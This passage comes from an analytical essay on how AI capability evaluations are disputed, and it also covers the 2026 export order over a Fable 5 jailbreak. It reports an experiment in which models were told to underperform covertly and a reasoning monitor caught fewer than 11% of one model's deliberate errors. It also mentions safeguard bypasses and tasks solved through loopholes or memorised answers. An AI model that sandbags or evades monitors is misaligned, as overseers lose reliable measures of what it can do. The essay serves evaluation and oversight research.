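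The evaluator also has its own interest in the results. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, and the government's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate Chinese models. When CAISI published its first DeepSeek evaluation in September 2025, covering three models and 19 benchmarks, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". A reader could reasonably be suspicious of a report released with such a statement.

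CAISI's findings have not always fit that message. In 2025 it reported that an American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance. But in May 2026 it reported that V4 Pro cost less on five of seven benchmarks than GPT-5.4 mini, the only American model that met CAISI's criteria for comparison. The May report also calls V4 Pro the most capable Chinese model CAISI had evaluated, and it contains no statement from a politician.

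The advance commitment also offers some protection against bias, but CAISI's report does not point to any public record of it, so outsiders have to trust that CAISI made it. CAISI could easily fix this by publishing a dated list of benchmarks before the next model comes out. An agency could still fill such a list with subjects in which it expects its own country's models to do well.

The budgets are harder to judge. DeepSeek attributes V4 Pro's reasoning results to "the expansion of reasoning tokens", and CAISI's formula counts output tokens at the full rate, so the limit may have hurt V4 Pro more than models that produce less output. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) provides evidence against this for hacking. It reports that V4 Pro performed comparably to Claude Opus 4.5 on short tasks with 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and on a larger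 set of tasks with 50 million tokens.

Equal token budgets can also differ greatly in price. Using list prices, UK AISI estimates that a 100-million-token run on a simulated network costs about $85 with Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with V4 Pro, though it notes that its own costs may have differed. At these prices, a buyer comparing models at equal cost could give V4 Pro about 70 times as many tokens.

The most serious doubt concerns the harness. DeepSeek reported 80.6% for V4 Pro on SWE-bench Verified, and CAISI measured 74%. CAISI later gave a standard error of 2.8 points for its score, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. CAISI warns that its scores on this benchmark tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in prompt, harness and token budget. PortBench also tests agents on software engineering, and CAISI ran it in the same plain harness, so whatever lowered V4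 Pro's score on SWE-bench Verified could have lowered it on PortBench too.

CAISI tested all the models under the same conditions, so a handicap that affected them equally would cancel out. But earlier comparisons of harnesses found that a harness can affect one model much more than another. A control run of SWE-bench Verified in DeepSeek's own setup would have shown how much of the shortfall came from CAISI's setup. The Center for AI Safety ran this kind of control for the GPT-5.4 models by testing them in Codex.

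### What other measurements of the lag found

Other evaluators' estimates of V4 Pro's lag range from about two months to more than seven. Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) put V4 Pro at 52 on its index at the end of April, compared with 60 for GPT-5.5. *How far behind is open-source AI?* matches each open model with the earliest proprietary model to reach the same score on that index. It matches V4 Pro with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which gives a lag of 2.2 months.

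On UK AISI's private hacking tests, V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5, a model five months older, on short tasks. On a long simulated attack, it did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the frontier. UK AISI treats the long attacks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. It also says it probably slightly underestimated open models because it made no special effort to elicit their full ability.

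*How far behind are open models*, an analysis by the people who run the WeirdML benchmark, compares open models in general with closed ones on 17 benchmarks, eight of them private. It counts the months between the first closed model and the first open model to reach a given score. Epoch AI makes a similar comparison with its own index, which combines many benchmarks.

| Measured by | Tests | Open models covered | Lag in months |
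|---|---|---|---|
| *How far behind is open-source AI?* | Artificial Analysis' index | V4 Pro | 2.2 |
| Epoch AI | Epoch's index | The best since January 2026 | 4 on average |
| UK AISI | Short hacking tasks | V4 Pro | 5 |
| UK AISI | A long simulated attack | V4 Pro | More than 7 |
| CAISI | Its suite in five domains | V4 Pro | About 8 |
| *How far behind are open models* | Public benchmarks | All | 4 to 6 |
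| *How far behind are open models* | Private benchmarks | All | 8 to 10 |

CAISI's result is at the high end for V4 Pro. It agrees well with the private benchmarks in the last row, which are different tests run by different people. This agreement is the best reply to the complaint that only the US government can check CAISI's tests.

Shared flaws could explain part of the agreement. Evaluators who want to protect private questions often run open models through third-party hosts, and faulty hosting would make the lag look longer. CAISI avoided this by hosting V4 Pro itself. The WeirdML researchers add that private tests are more exposed to some developers than to others. OpenAI has access to much of FrontierMath, and ARC Prize's semi-private questions have passed through some closed models' interfaces. Any resulting advantage would go to closed models and exaggerate the lag.

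Artificial Analysis moved toward private tests during 2026 "to prevent gaming". The October version of its index gives 60% of its weight to private tests or hidden answers, according to *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (杨, 2026), a report on the Chinese site DoNews. The gap between the best open model and the leader grew from 3 points to 12. But the new version also puts much more weight on agent tasks, where open models tend to be weaker, so private questions may account for only part of the increase.

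### The evaluations of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

CAISI applied much the same method to GLM-5.2, an open model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. Z.ai had called it the strongest open-source model on standard coding benchmarks and described its capability as "roughly positioned between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8" at similar token use. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) accepts that it was probably the strongest open model for coding but disputes the comparison with Claude. GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% on PortBench, while Opus 4.8 scored 60.7%. The standard errors are 4.5 and 4.0 points, so the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. GLM-5.2 also trailed Opus 4.8 on the public SWE-bench Verified, scoring 75.3% against 87.1%.

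PortBench can show that GLM-5.2 is well behind the Claude models, but its standard errors of four or five points are too large for it to rank models that are close together. Opus 4.6 scored 60% on it in May, almost the same as the newer Opus 4.8, although the two were about eight points apart on SWE-bench Verified.

The controls were better this time. CAISI reproduced Z.ai's figures on two benchmarks, GPQA Diamond and AIME 2026 (a mathematics test), partly to check that a compressed version of the model, which Z.ai seems to serve to its customers, performed as well as the original. CAISI also found that scores on the three mathematics benchmarks were 5–10% lower without Z.ai's recommended prompt, so an evaluator using a generic prompt would have reported a shortfall caused entirely by that prompt. Neither control was an agent test, so the doubt about the harness remains.

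Overall, CAISI judged GLM-5.2 similar to GPT-5.2, which was about six months old. This does not show that Chinese developers had narrowed the gap since V4 Pro, because CAISI had changed its benchmarks. It had dropped ARC-AGI-2, where V4 Pro trailed Opus 4.6 by the most, and added ExploitBench, which tests turning software flaws into working attacks. On hacking, CAISI found GLM-5.2 similar to Opus 4.6, and UK AISI reached the same conclusion with its own short tasks. In November, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* placed the successor, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind on Epoch AI's index of hacking tests.

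When Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July, it published scores on 35 benchmarks. The model beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). A week later, UK AISI and CAISI reported that Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench. The leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Kimi K3 did not gain full control of the target in any of the 41 tasks, while the leading models did so in 20 on average. The institutes tested the American models with system-level safeguards off, so the comparison reflects what those models can do rather than what the public can get from them.

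This result tests a much narrower claim than the evaluation of V4 Pro did. The institutes ran only a few tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model before releasing its weights. Their estimate of its overall hacking ability comes from ExploitBench alone, so they give it a wider margin of error. ExploitBench scores may also be less stable than their small standard errors suggest. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% in CAISI's own report, with a standard error of 0.9 points, and 24% in the joint assessment two weeks later, which does not explain the change.

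## Who has to prove what

CAISI's scores for the Chinese models were lower than their developers' claims suggested. In each case, a defender of the developer could object that CAISI had not elicited the model's best performance. That objection is always possible, because a model that fails a task with one harness and budget may pass it with another. A developer can't make the same objection when the independent result is higher than its own, because one success without cheating shows that the model can do the task, however many earlier testers failed.

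Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that evaluations can set a lower bound on a model's ability but not an upper bound. A model that fails a task might still succeed with further training, other tools or a new way of prompting. They add that nobody has a principled way to tell when a model has shown everything it can do.

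The burden of proof should therefore depend on the direction of the disagreement. If the evaluator measures more capability than the developer reported, the evaluator has a demonstrated success, and the developer has to show why it doesn't count. If the evaluator measures less, that failure doesn't refute the developer's claim, so someone has to supply the information that would.

### Cases of weak testing

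Several published capability tests have turned out to be far too weak, which gives developers and their critics good reason to worry. In 2024, Meta released a set of hacking tests and concluded from the low scores that language models in their current state were unlikely to disrupt cyberattack or defense. Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security research team Project Zero, reran Meta's setup that June and got similarly low scores. They then gave the models room to reason, suitable tools and several attempts, and the top score on one group of tests rose from 0.05 to 1.00. The same model reached only 0.20 when Meta's original prompt was repeated 20 times, so most of the gain came from the better setup.

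The model was OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, so Meta had not underrated its own product, and Project Zero belongs to a competitor. Glazunov and Brand also thought that models needed to improve substantially before they would matter much in security researchers' daily work. Meta's conclusion may well have been right in 2024, but the low scores Meta reported were poor evidence for it.

In February 2025, Anthropic published results for its own Claude 3.7 Sonnet on part of RE-Bench, METR's set of machine learning research tasks. The model scored 0.24, and its predecessor, the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 0.21. But METR had already measured 0.51 for the predecessor on the same tasks. The two evaluators' scores for that model differed by ten times the improvement Anthropic measured from one model to the next. Anthropic cautioned that its scores weren't directly comparable with METR's.

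In 2025, Google DeepMind reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, then corrected it to about 0.72 after recalculating it to allow the model several attempts.

Giving a model several attempts at each task, and counting the task as solved if any attempt works, is different from publishing the best total of several runs. A model that succeeds 10% of the time has about a 65% chance of solving a task at least once in ten independent attempts. If the user can tell which attempt worked, for instance by running the code, this is a fair measure of how useful the model is. Anthropic once planned to count one success in ten attempts as a pass, reasoning that people could probably raise a 10% success rate substantially with little effort. By mid-2025, both Anthropic and OpenAI were giving their models a single attempt at AI research tasks.

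Three striking cases show that the error from weak testing can be much larger than the difference between one model and its successor, but they can't show how common weak testing was.

### What newer system cards do differently

In the system card for GPT-6 Astra (September 2026), OpenAI calls its results a lower bound and lists changes that could raise them, including more prompting, further training and longer runs. Where it has trained Astra to refuse, it also tests a "helpful-only" version without that training. On some hacking tests, it counts the best of several attempts. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, tested Astra with OpenAI's classifiers turned off.

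Removing refusals does not always raise a score. On one test of predicting how a protein behaves, the ordinary model scored 0.40 and the helpful-only version scored 0.35. OpenAI reported the higher figure, which is the right choice when the aim is to avoid underestimating a danger.

On OpenAI's 60-question test of hands-on biological knowledge, Astra scored 63.33% (38 questions) as marked and 90% (54) when refusals and partial answers counted as successes. The warning level is 80% (48). To reach it, Astra would have needed to get ten of the 16 questions it refused or only partly answered right. It got 38 of the other 44 right (86%), so ten of 16 seems likely unless those 16 questions were much harder. OpenAI treats Astra as High in biology and chemistry as a precaution, but acknowledges that laboratory studies might later change that conclusion.

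Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with different safeguards. Anthropic tested several snapshots of the model, including a helpful-only one, because refusals lowered some of the biology scores. Anthropic finds it hard to say with full confidence whether the model could significantly help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, so it treats the model as if it could.

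One weakness is that the helpful-only snapshot came from earlier in training. Anthropic therefore had no version that was both finished and unrestricted for the tests where the finished model refused too often, although it considers the earlier snapshot representative. The snapshot also refused or underperformed on a small share of the tasks.

Deliberate underperformance is a harder problem. When OpenAI instructed Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol to do badly on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, both lowered their accuracy from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told them to avoid detection, a monitor that read their reasoning still caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate errors but fewer than 11% of Astra's. OpenAI concludes that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that chose to underperform covertly. A low score reported by a developer is therefore weaker evidence that a model lacks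 a capability than it was a year ago, even if the developer tried hard to get the model to perform well.

### When the independent result is higher

When the developer's and independent measurements of a dangerous ability differ, the higher figure should stand until someone shows that it came from something other than the model's ability, such as cheating, leaked answers or faulty grading.

The rule works well on Project Zero's other group of tests. Meta had measured 0.16 for GPT-4 Turbo there, and Glazunov and Brand got 0.76. They then noticed that some tasks had an unintended, much easier solution. With that loophole closed, their score fell to 0.55, while Meta's original setup got 0.12. The loophole explained part of the gap, but a large gap remained, so it would have been wrong to dismiss the whole 0.76 because of the loophole.

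OpenAI met a similar problem with Astra's score of 100% on ExploitBench. It suspected that Astra had seen some of the public flaws in training, because on one task the model failed with the flaw it was given and succeeded by recalling another. OpenAI built a second version of the test from flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra still did far better than Sol, and OpenAI classed it as Critical for cybersecurity. A new test like this is the best way to resolve a dispute over whether a score is an artifact, since it can prove either side right.

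But the rule works badly for METR's highest estimate for Sol, which counted cheating as success. No one had seen the model do 270 hours of work. The rule should apply only to successes that people have examined, and any extrapolation from them has to be justified separately. An evaluator who measures more capability than the developer reported should therefore provide the transcripts of the successful runs and check for cheating and leaked answers. If the successes hold up, the developer has to show that they were artifacts.

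### How likely the danger has to be

"Until someone shows" leaves open how convincing the showing must be. The answer depends on the cost of each mistake. Let p be the probability that the higher figure is real, D the cost of a needless precaution, and L the loss from a missed danger, over and above what the precaution would have cost. Acting on the figure wastes D with probability 1 − p. Ignoring it loses L with probability p. Acting is the cheaper choice on average when

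p × L > (1 − p) × D, or p > D / (D + L)

Suppose the loss from ignoring a real excess (L) is 20 times the loss from acting on a false one (D). Acting then has the lower expected loss whenever the probability that the excess is real is above 1/21, or about 5%. If reviewers put that probability at 40%, ignoring the excess has an expected loss of 8D, compared with 0.6D for acting on it. A developer who wants to set the figure aside has to show that it is more than 95% likely to be an artifact. A plausible story about what might have gone wrong in the evaluator's test would not be enough.

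| L as a multiple of D | Act if the figure is more likely to be real than |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 5 | 17% |
| 20 | 5% |
| 100 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% |

The formula assumes that the precaution would prevent the whole loss. If it would prevent only half, L is halved and the 5% threshold rises to about 9%. A temporary measure, such as delaying a release while both sides read the transcripts, usually costs less than permanent safeguards, so it is worth taking at a lower probability if the delay is long enough to settle the question.

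D is not trivial either. Claude Fable 5's safeguards intervened on about 35% of professional tasks in Agents' Last Exam. Anthropic acknowledges that Fable 5.1's classifiers will still block some harmless requests because the company chose a wide safety margin.

### Objections to acting on the higher figure

**Elicitation has no natural limit.** An evaluator can always try another prompt, add a tool or train the model further, so a developer could never finish proving that a model is safe to release. Project Zero's results partly support this objection, because they show that a plateau under one kind of elicitation is little evidence of a plateau under others. With Meta's setup and a better way of detecting success, scores had leveled off by 20 attempts, but with Project Zero's own setup they kept rising. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro went from 0.60 at 20 attempts to 0.68 at 40, and it reached 0.76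 at 20 attempts when each could run for twice as many steps. These scores predate the closing of the loophole.

Testing for misuse does have a practical limit, because evaluators need only get more out of a model than the people they are worried about could. Barnett and Thiergart accept this in principle, though they doubted in 2024 that evaluations were meeting the standard. A developer and an evaluator could agree beforehand on the attempts, tokens, tools and specialist hours that a determined attacker might have, and stop testing at that point. This doesn't work for the risk that a model acts harmfully on its own initiative because, as Barnett and Thiergart point out, such a model might use abilities that no human tester had managed to draw out.

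A criminal doesn't have a helpful-only version of Astra or a team of virologists, so a score obtained with them overstates what an ordinary user can do. This is true of a closed model as long as its safeguards hold and nobody steals its weights. Barnett and Thiergart cite experts who believed determined states could steal the weights of leading closed models. With a downloadable model, attackers have much the same access as evaluators.

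A developer who objects that few people can reach a capability accepts that the capability exists. The developer is then making a claim about its safeguards and security, and needs evidence for both. The capability can also become easier to reach. In 2024, Project Zero had to build its own system to let a model run code and check its results, but any customer can now buy products that do much the same.

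**People disagree about L.** A company may think a missed danger would be five times as bad as a needless precaution, while a security agency thinks it would be 100 times as bad. Their thresholds for acting are 17% and 1%, so they disagree about what to do only when the probability lies between those figures. If the transcripts show a model completing the task with no sign of cheating, the probability is likely well above 17%, and both should act. The dispute matters more when the evidence is weak, such as a single success in 50 attempts that nobody can repeat.

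The company also bears most of D, in delayed sales and annoyed customers, while the public bears most of L. This gives the company a reason to underestimate both L and p, so it shouldn't be the only party to estimate them. L can also be set too high. Someone who sets L at 1,000 times D will act when p reaches 0.1%, and it would be hard to get p below that for any strong model, so the threshold would no longer separate worrying results from ordinary ones.

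### When the independent result is lower

When an independent score is lower than the developer's, the missing evidence is usually the developer's settings, its logs and the exact version of the model it tested. The developer should supply them, mainly because nobody else can. In the dispute over o3's FrontierMath score, for example, only OpenAI could have told the possible causes apart.

The developer also chose to publish the number and benefits from it. If evaluators had to prove a published score wrong without knowing its settings, a company would do best to disclose as little as possible. Disclosure takes little effort, since the developer already had to choose the settings to run the test, and keeping the logs takes only storage.

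American advertising law already requires firms to have a "reasonable basis" for any objective claim before they publish it, according to a Federal Trade Commission policy statement (FTC, 1984). A firm without one breaks the law even if the claim later turns out to be true, although the FTC will often not pursue such a case. How much evidence a firm needs depends on the type of claim and product, the consequences if the claim is false, the benefits if it is true, the cost of getting evidence, and what experts consider reasonable. A firm that advertises that "tests prove" something must have at least the evidence the advertisement describes.

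A benchmark score is a claim that a particular test gave a particular result, so the natural evidence for it is the record of that test. The FTC's limits on evidence produced after a claim are useful here too. The agency may consider such evidence if it clarifies what the firm already had, but it won't let a firm create entirely new support to replace inadequate evidence. By that standard, the makers of Reflection 70B could have used their post-mortem to explain their original logs but not to replace them.

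### The Workado case

In its 2025 complaint *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*, the FTC applied the rule to a claim about AI accuracy. Workado sold an "AI Content Detector" that classified text as written by a person or a program. It advertised 98.3% accuracy on text from ChatGPT, Claude and other models.

Students in Norway, not Workado, built the underlying model for an undergraduate thesis. They trained it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT, then tested it on academic and non-academic text and published the results. According to the FTC, Workado took its 98.3% figure from the academic results and ran no tests on marketing copy, which was most of what its customers submitted. On a mixture of human and AI-written non-academic text, the students' best accuracy was 74.5%. The model recognized AI-written non-academic text only 53.2% of the time.

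The FTC then confused two measures itself. Its April 2025 press release gave 53% as the detector's accuracy on general-purpose content, but in the complaint, 53.2% is the share of AI-written text that the detector caught, and 74.5% is its best accuracy on a mixture of AI and human text. If both figures come from one test with equal amounts of each kind of text, the detector must have recognized about 96% of the human writing. An accuracy of 74.5% is still far below what Workado advertised, but the detector would have missed much of the AI text while rarely mislabeling human writing.

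Workado settled, so no court tested the allegations. Under the consent order, described in the FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025), the company may make claims about how well its detectors work only if it has competent and reliable evidence. It must keep that evidence and post a description of it on the product's web page within a day of making a claim. The FTC gave the order final approval by a 3-0 vote.

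Workado's 98.3% was a real test score, but the company applied it to a use that the test didn't cover. Similarly, o3's 25% came from a preview that customers never got. The one-day posting rule would suit launch posts well.

The FTC's order against Workado binds only that company. The FTC's rule protects buyers from exaggerated claims, and it isn't clear that it covers a statement in a system card that a model lacks a dangerous ability. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025), the standards of evidence for AI performance claims are still developing and will probably require information about a model's testing and training.

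### What the evaluator owes first

Developers can fairly object to a rule that makes them answer every low score. Anyone with customer access can run a benchmark badly, and a company can't debug every stranger's software. Competent evaluators make mistakes too. ARC Prize's harness caused much of Sol's shortfall on ARC-AGI-3, and OpenAI had to find the problem. On this view, evaluators should first show that their setup is sound.

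Evaluators should try to reproduce the developer's result, usually with a control run that copies the developer's setup. CAISI did one for DeepSeek V4 Pro, and Glazunov and Brand reran Meta's tests before changing anything. Evaluators can't copy a setup the developer hasn't described, so the developer should first state its settings. Evaluators should then try to reproduce them before anyone demands the developer's logs.

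| Stage | Who acts | What they supply | If they don't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing a score | Developer | Model version, harness, reasoning effort, token budget, number of attempts | Nobody can check the score, and readers should discount it |
| Getting a lower score | Evaluator | A control run with the developer's settings, and its own logs | The shortfall may come from the evaluator's setup |
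| The control run is also too low | Developer | Its answers on the tasks where the results differ, and access to the version it tested | The developer's figure remains unsupported |
| The control run matches | Evaluator | The reason for preferring its own setup | The developer's figure stands for the developer's setup |

Some developers will have good reasons to hold material back. The Frontier Model Forum warns that perfect reproduction may be impossible if it would expose sensitive techniques, or if the test depends on infrastructure that a company can't share securely. These reasons apply more to a bioweapons test than to a coding benchmark, and more to prompts and harness code than to a token limit. A developer can show confidential material to one evaluator under contract. The Forum suggests concentrating reruns on results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a decision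 threshold, which would keep the number of requests for confidential material manageable.

If the developer still supplies nothing after a sound control run, the evaluator can call the score unsupported but not false, because the original run may have happened as the developer described.

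## Escalating a disagreement that the two sides cannot settle

An evaluator who has called a score unsupported can often stop there, because readers will discount the score and little else depends on it. But if a release, a purchase or a set of safeguards depends on the disputed result, someone has to decide what to do before the two sides agree. No AI body has adopted a standard order of steps for escalating such a dispute. The table lists steps from mildest to most severe.

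| Step | What triggers it | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Private query with evidence | The gap is too large for chance, and the evaluator can't find the cause alone | The developer doesn't answer, or answers after the decision that mattered |
| Joint rerun | Each side keeps getting its own figure in its own setup | The sides disagree about what the result means, which a rerun can't settle |
| Retest by a third body | One side doesn't trust the other's machines, tasks or motives | No available body has the access, the skill and independence from both sides |
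| Notice to the developer's safety leadership or board | A release or safety decision rests on the result, and the staff who ran the test can't change that decision | The people who receive the notice also want the release |
| Notice to a regulator | The developer won't act on a danger to people outside the company | The regulator lacks legal power or technical staff, or acts before checking the evidence |
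| Restriction of the model | Waiting for a better measurement would probably cost more than the restriction | The restriction covers too much, or comes too late |

A private query can settle the disagreement, as when Nicholas Carlini prompted the CORE-Bench team to recheck Claude Opus 4.5's score. The query should include the settings, the logs and a date after which the evaluator will take the next step, because otherwise the developer can stay silent without consequence.

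Before a joint rerun, the two sides should agree on how large a difference they will accept, how many runs to do and whose figure will stand, because once the results are in, each side will know which rules favor it.

Confidentiality contracts can block the later steps. OpenAI had to approve METR's text on GPT-5.6 Sol before publication, and an evaluator under similar terms may not be free to take its evidence to a regulator. Evaluators should negotiate permission to do so before testing starts.

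How to escalate also depends on whether the developer overstated or understated the model's ability. An exaggerated coding score is not a reason to restrict a model, and the natural US regulator for that complaint is the FTC. If an evaluator finds more of a dangerous ability than the developer reported, the evaluator may have good reason to tell the developer and the regulator on the same day.

AI evaluators have few precedents for a formal retest, but other fields have long had written rules for retests, including how large a gap must be to count as a discrepancy and which result to accept.

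### MLPerf's objections and audits

MLPerf is a family of benchmarks that measure how fast computer systems train and run AI models. Hardware makers and cloud companies submit their own results, and the industry association MLCommons publishes them together. The submitters are competitors, so they have a strong incentive to look for each other's mistakes.

The sample schedule in MLPerf's submission rules, as of 2024, allows 26 days between submission and publication. Every submitter must review at least one other submission and has a week to file objections. An objection must cite the offending lines of code and the rule they break. The two companies first try to resolve it themselves. If they can't, a review committee looks for "grudging consensus". If that fails, the submitters vote, with one vote per organization. Companies may vote on objections to their own submissions, since their competitors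 are voting too. A chair who has not submitted anything breaks a tie, or a random number generator breaks it if no chair is willing.

A company that loses the dispute must fix its submission. If the committee rejects the fix, the company must withdraw the result or move it to the Open division, which has looser rules. The committee may waive a fault that changes performance by less than 2% and doesn't affect the ranking.

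MLPerf also audits some submissions. *MLPerf-Inference Audit Guidelines* (Jiang, 2022) describes how the auditor signs a non-disclosure agreement, gets access to the submitter's machine, checks that its hardware and software match what the submitter declared, and chooses which benchmarks to rerun. The session takes at least four hours. By convention, a difference of 2% is "materially different". The auditor can also check whether the system has stored the expected answers by asking for a small change to the model, after which its accuracy should collapse while its speed stays about the same. AI evaluators similarly change a task's hidden rule to see whether a model follows the old one.

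If the audit reproduces the submitted figure, that figure stands and is not replaced by the auditor's. After publication, objections are limited to faults whose correction would cut performance by more than 5%. At least four MLPerf chairs screen the objection, then appoint an investigator with no conflict of interest, who writes a short report that includes the submitter's reply. Under MLCommons' *MLPerf Results Messaging Guidelines*, a company that runs an MLPerf benchmark without submitting the result for review must disclose that the result is unverified.

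A drawback of this process is that outsiders cannot tell from the final table which results were disputed, because the committee's deliberations and votes are confidential and its decisions set no precedent.

### Retesting a car's fuel economy

US car makers test their own vehicles and report the results to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which can call in any test vehicle and repeat the test. The Code of Federal Regulations sets out the procedure in *Review of fuel economy and CO2 emission data, testing by the Administrator* (August 2026 text).

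Suppose a maker reports 40.0 miles per gallon and the EPA measures 38.0. If the agency judges that to be a disparity, it tests again. If the second result is 38.2, it agrees with the first, and the official figure becomes the harmonic mean of the EPA's two results, 38.1. (The harmonic mean averages the fuel used per mile.) If the second result were 39.9, in line with the maker's claim, the EPA's figure would still replace the maker's. If no results agree after four EPA tests, the agency rejects the vehicle as a source of data.

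The rule sets no percentage threshold for a disparity in the EPA's own tests, but it does set one for the confirmatory tests that makers sometimes have to run themselves, for example on a configuration that previously failed an emission standard. If the new result differs from the original by 3% or more, the maker must test again or accept the lower figure. If the third result also differs from both earlier ones by 3% or more, the maker must run a fourth test or accept the lowest of the three.

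The EPA can also reject all of a maker's fuel-economy data if its own results and the maker's correlate too poorly. The rejection lasts until someone finds the cause and the maker shows that its data are valid. The companion rule on emissions, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Confirmatory certification testing*, lets the agency issue a conditional certificate so that sales can start before it finishes its own tests. If the cars fail, the EPA suspends the certificate and the maker must stop putting them on the market. A maker that produces cars under such a certificate consents in advance to recall them at its own expense if they fail.

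### Tolerances for AI tests

A 2% or 3% tolerance would not work for most capability benchmarks. Chance in the model's answers alone gives a single run of GPT-5 on GPQA Diamond a standard deviation of about 1.4 points, so the difference between two honest runs has a standard deviation of about 2 points. Two such runs would differ by more than 2% roughly two times in five. A rule for AI benchmarks would have to set its tolerance in standard errors, or require enough runs to make a fixed margin meaningful.

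The rest of the procedure would be easier to apply to AI evaluations. A developer and an evaluator could agree to at most four reruns, after which neither figure would count. The developer could end the process early by accepting the less favorable figure, which is the lower one for a coding score and the higher one for a dangerous ability. The conditional certificate would also suit a developer that wants to release a model while an outside test is still running.

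### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The most severe step in the table came in June 2026, three days after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, the safeguarded public version of Claude Mythos 5. The disagreement was about the model's safeguards rather than a benchmark score. Anthropic had concluded that they made Fable 5's risks comparable to those of models already on the market. Amazon's researchers then reported a way around the safeguards, which suggested that the public could use more of the model's hacking ability than Anthropic had reported.

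*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) gives the fullest account of what happened. Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday, June 9. While stress-testing it, Amazon's researchers obtained information that could help in a cyberattack, and Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On Thursday, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding during a call with White House officials on an unrelated subject. They encouraged him to take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the administration's response to Mythos. Jassy told Bessent that day, adding that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every lab's leading models.

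Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, so a false alarm would have hurt Amazon too. Accounts differ on whether it acted unprompted. Nolan's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic's model* (2026) cites a Politico source who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called senior officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning.

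Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, requiring government approval before any foreign national could use Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. US export rules treat giving a foreign national access inside the country as an export, so the order covered foreign nationals living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no effective way to check its users' nationality, so it shut both models off for everyone by about 10 p.m. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the order as the first known US use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

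### The officials' account

David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, wrote that a highly credible partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards). The administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model. According to Sacks, Amodei refused, and the administration reluctantly issued the order. Sacks hoped for a quick repair and denied any connection with an earlier dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon.

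Senior White House officials also told Politico that the controls were a last resort after hours of requests. NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act* says the attempt to get a voluntary withdrawal lasted around 24 hours and involved Bessent, Lutnick and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross. According to *Inside the Whirlwind 24 Hours* (2026), a blog's retelling of Politico's reporting, the National Security Agency (NSA) reviewed Amazon's findings, and Amodei's defense of the safeguards did not persuade Bessent or Cairncross.

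Officials also complained about Anthropic's attitude. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that none of this would have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access instead of dismissing it as isolated. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), an administration official said Anthropic released the model knowing that someone could jailbreak it. Officials also accused the company of failing to honor a recent executive order on cybersecurity. In *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026), a senior official accused the company of "recklessness".

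Trust was low before Amazon's report. Herrera and Nolan, citing the Washington Post, say that Anthropic had extended access to Mythos to about 50 organizations beyond a list the government had approved. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of links to China. The NSA was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Semafor reported a suspicion that a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak, but said it was unclear what evidence the government had.

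### Anthropic's account

Anthropic published its reply the same night. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter contained no specifics and the government had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. Anthropic had reviewed a demonstration in which the technique exposed a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. It found that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify them without any bypass.

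The statement also defends the safeguards. The US government, UK AISI and private testers had spent thousands of hours attacking them before launch without finding a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities. Anthropic said at launch that perfect resistance is probably impossible for any company. Its strategy was to keep any jailbreak narrow or expensive and to catch misuse through monitoring, so it kept users' data for 30 days. It argued that a general standard of recalling models over one narrow jailbreak would halt nearly all new releases. It supported giving the government power to block unsafe models, but only through a transparent process based on technical facts.

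The two sides disagree about how much warning Anthropic received. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified the government several times about the planned release and heard no objection. The source said that the first threat came at 1 p.m. on Friday, gave the company 90 minutes to take the models down, and included no explanation. The source also denied that Anthropic had refused to resolve the issue. An official said that talks had already gone on for hours early that day. Both accounts of the timing could be true if the morning's talks included no ultimatum. But if Amazon's report arrived on Thursday night, as Axios says, officials can't have spent a full 24 hours negotiating before the letter.

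### How much ability the bypass exposed

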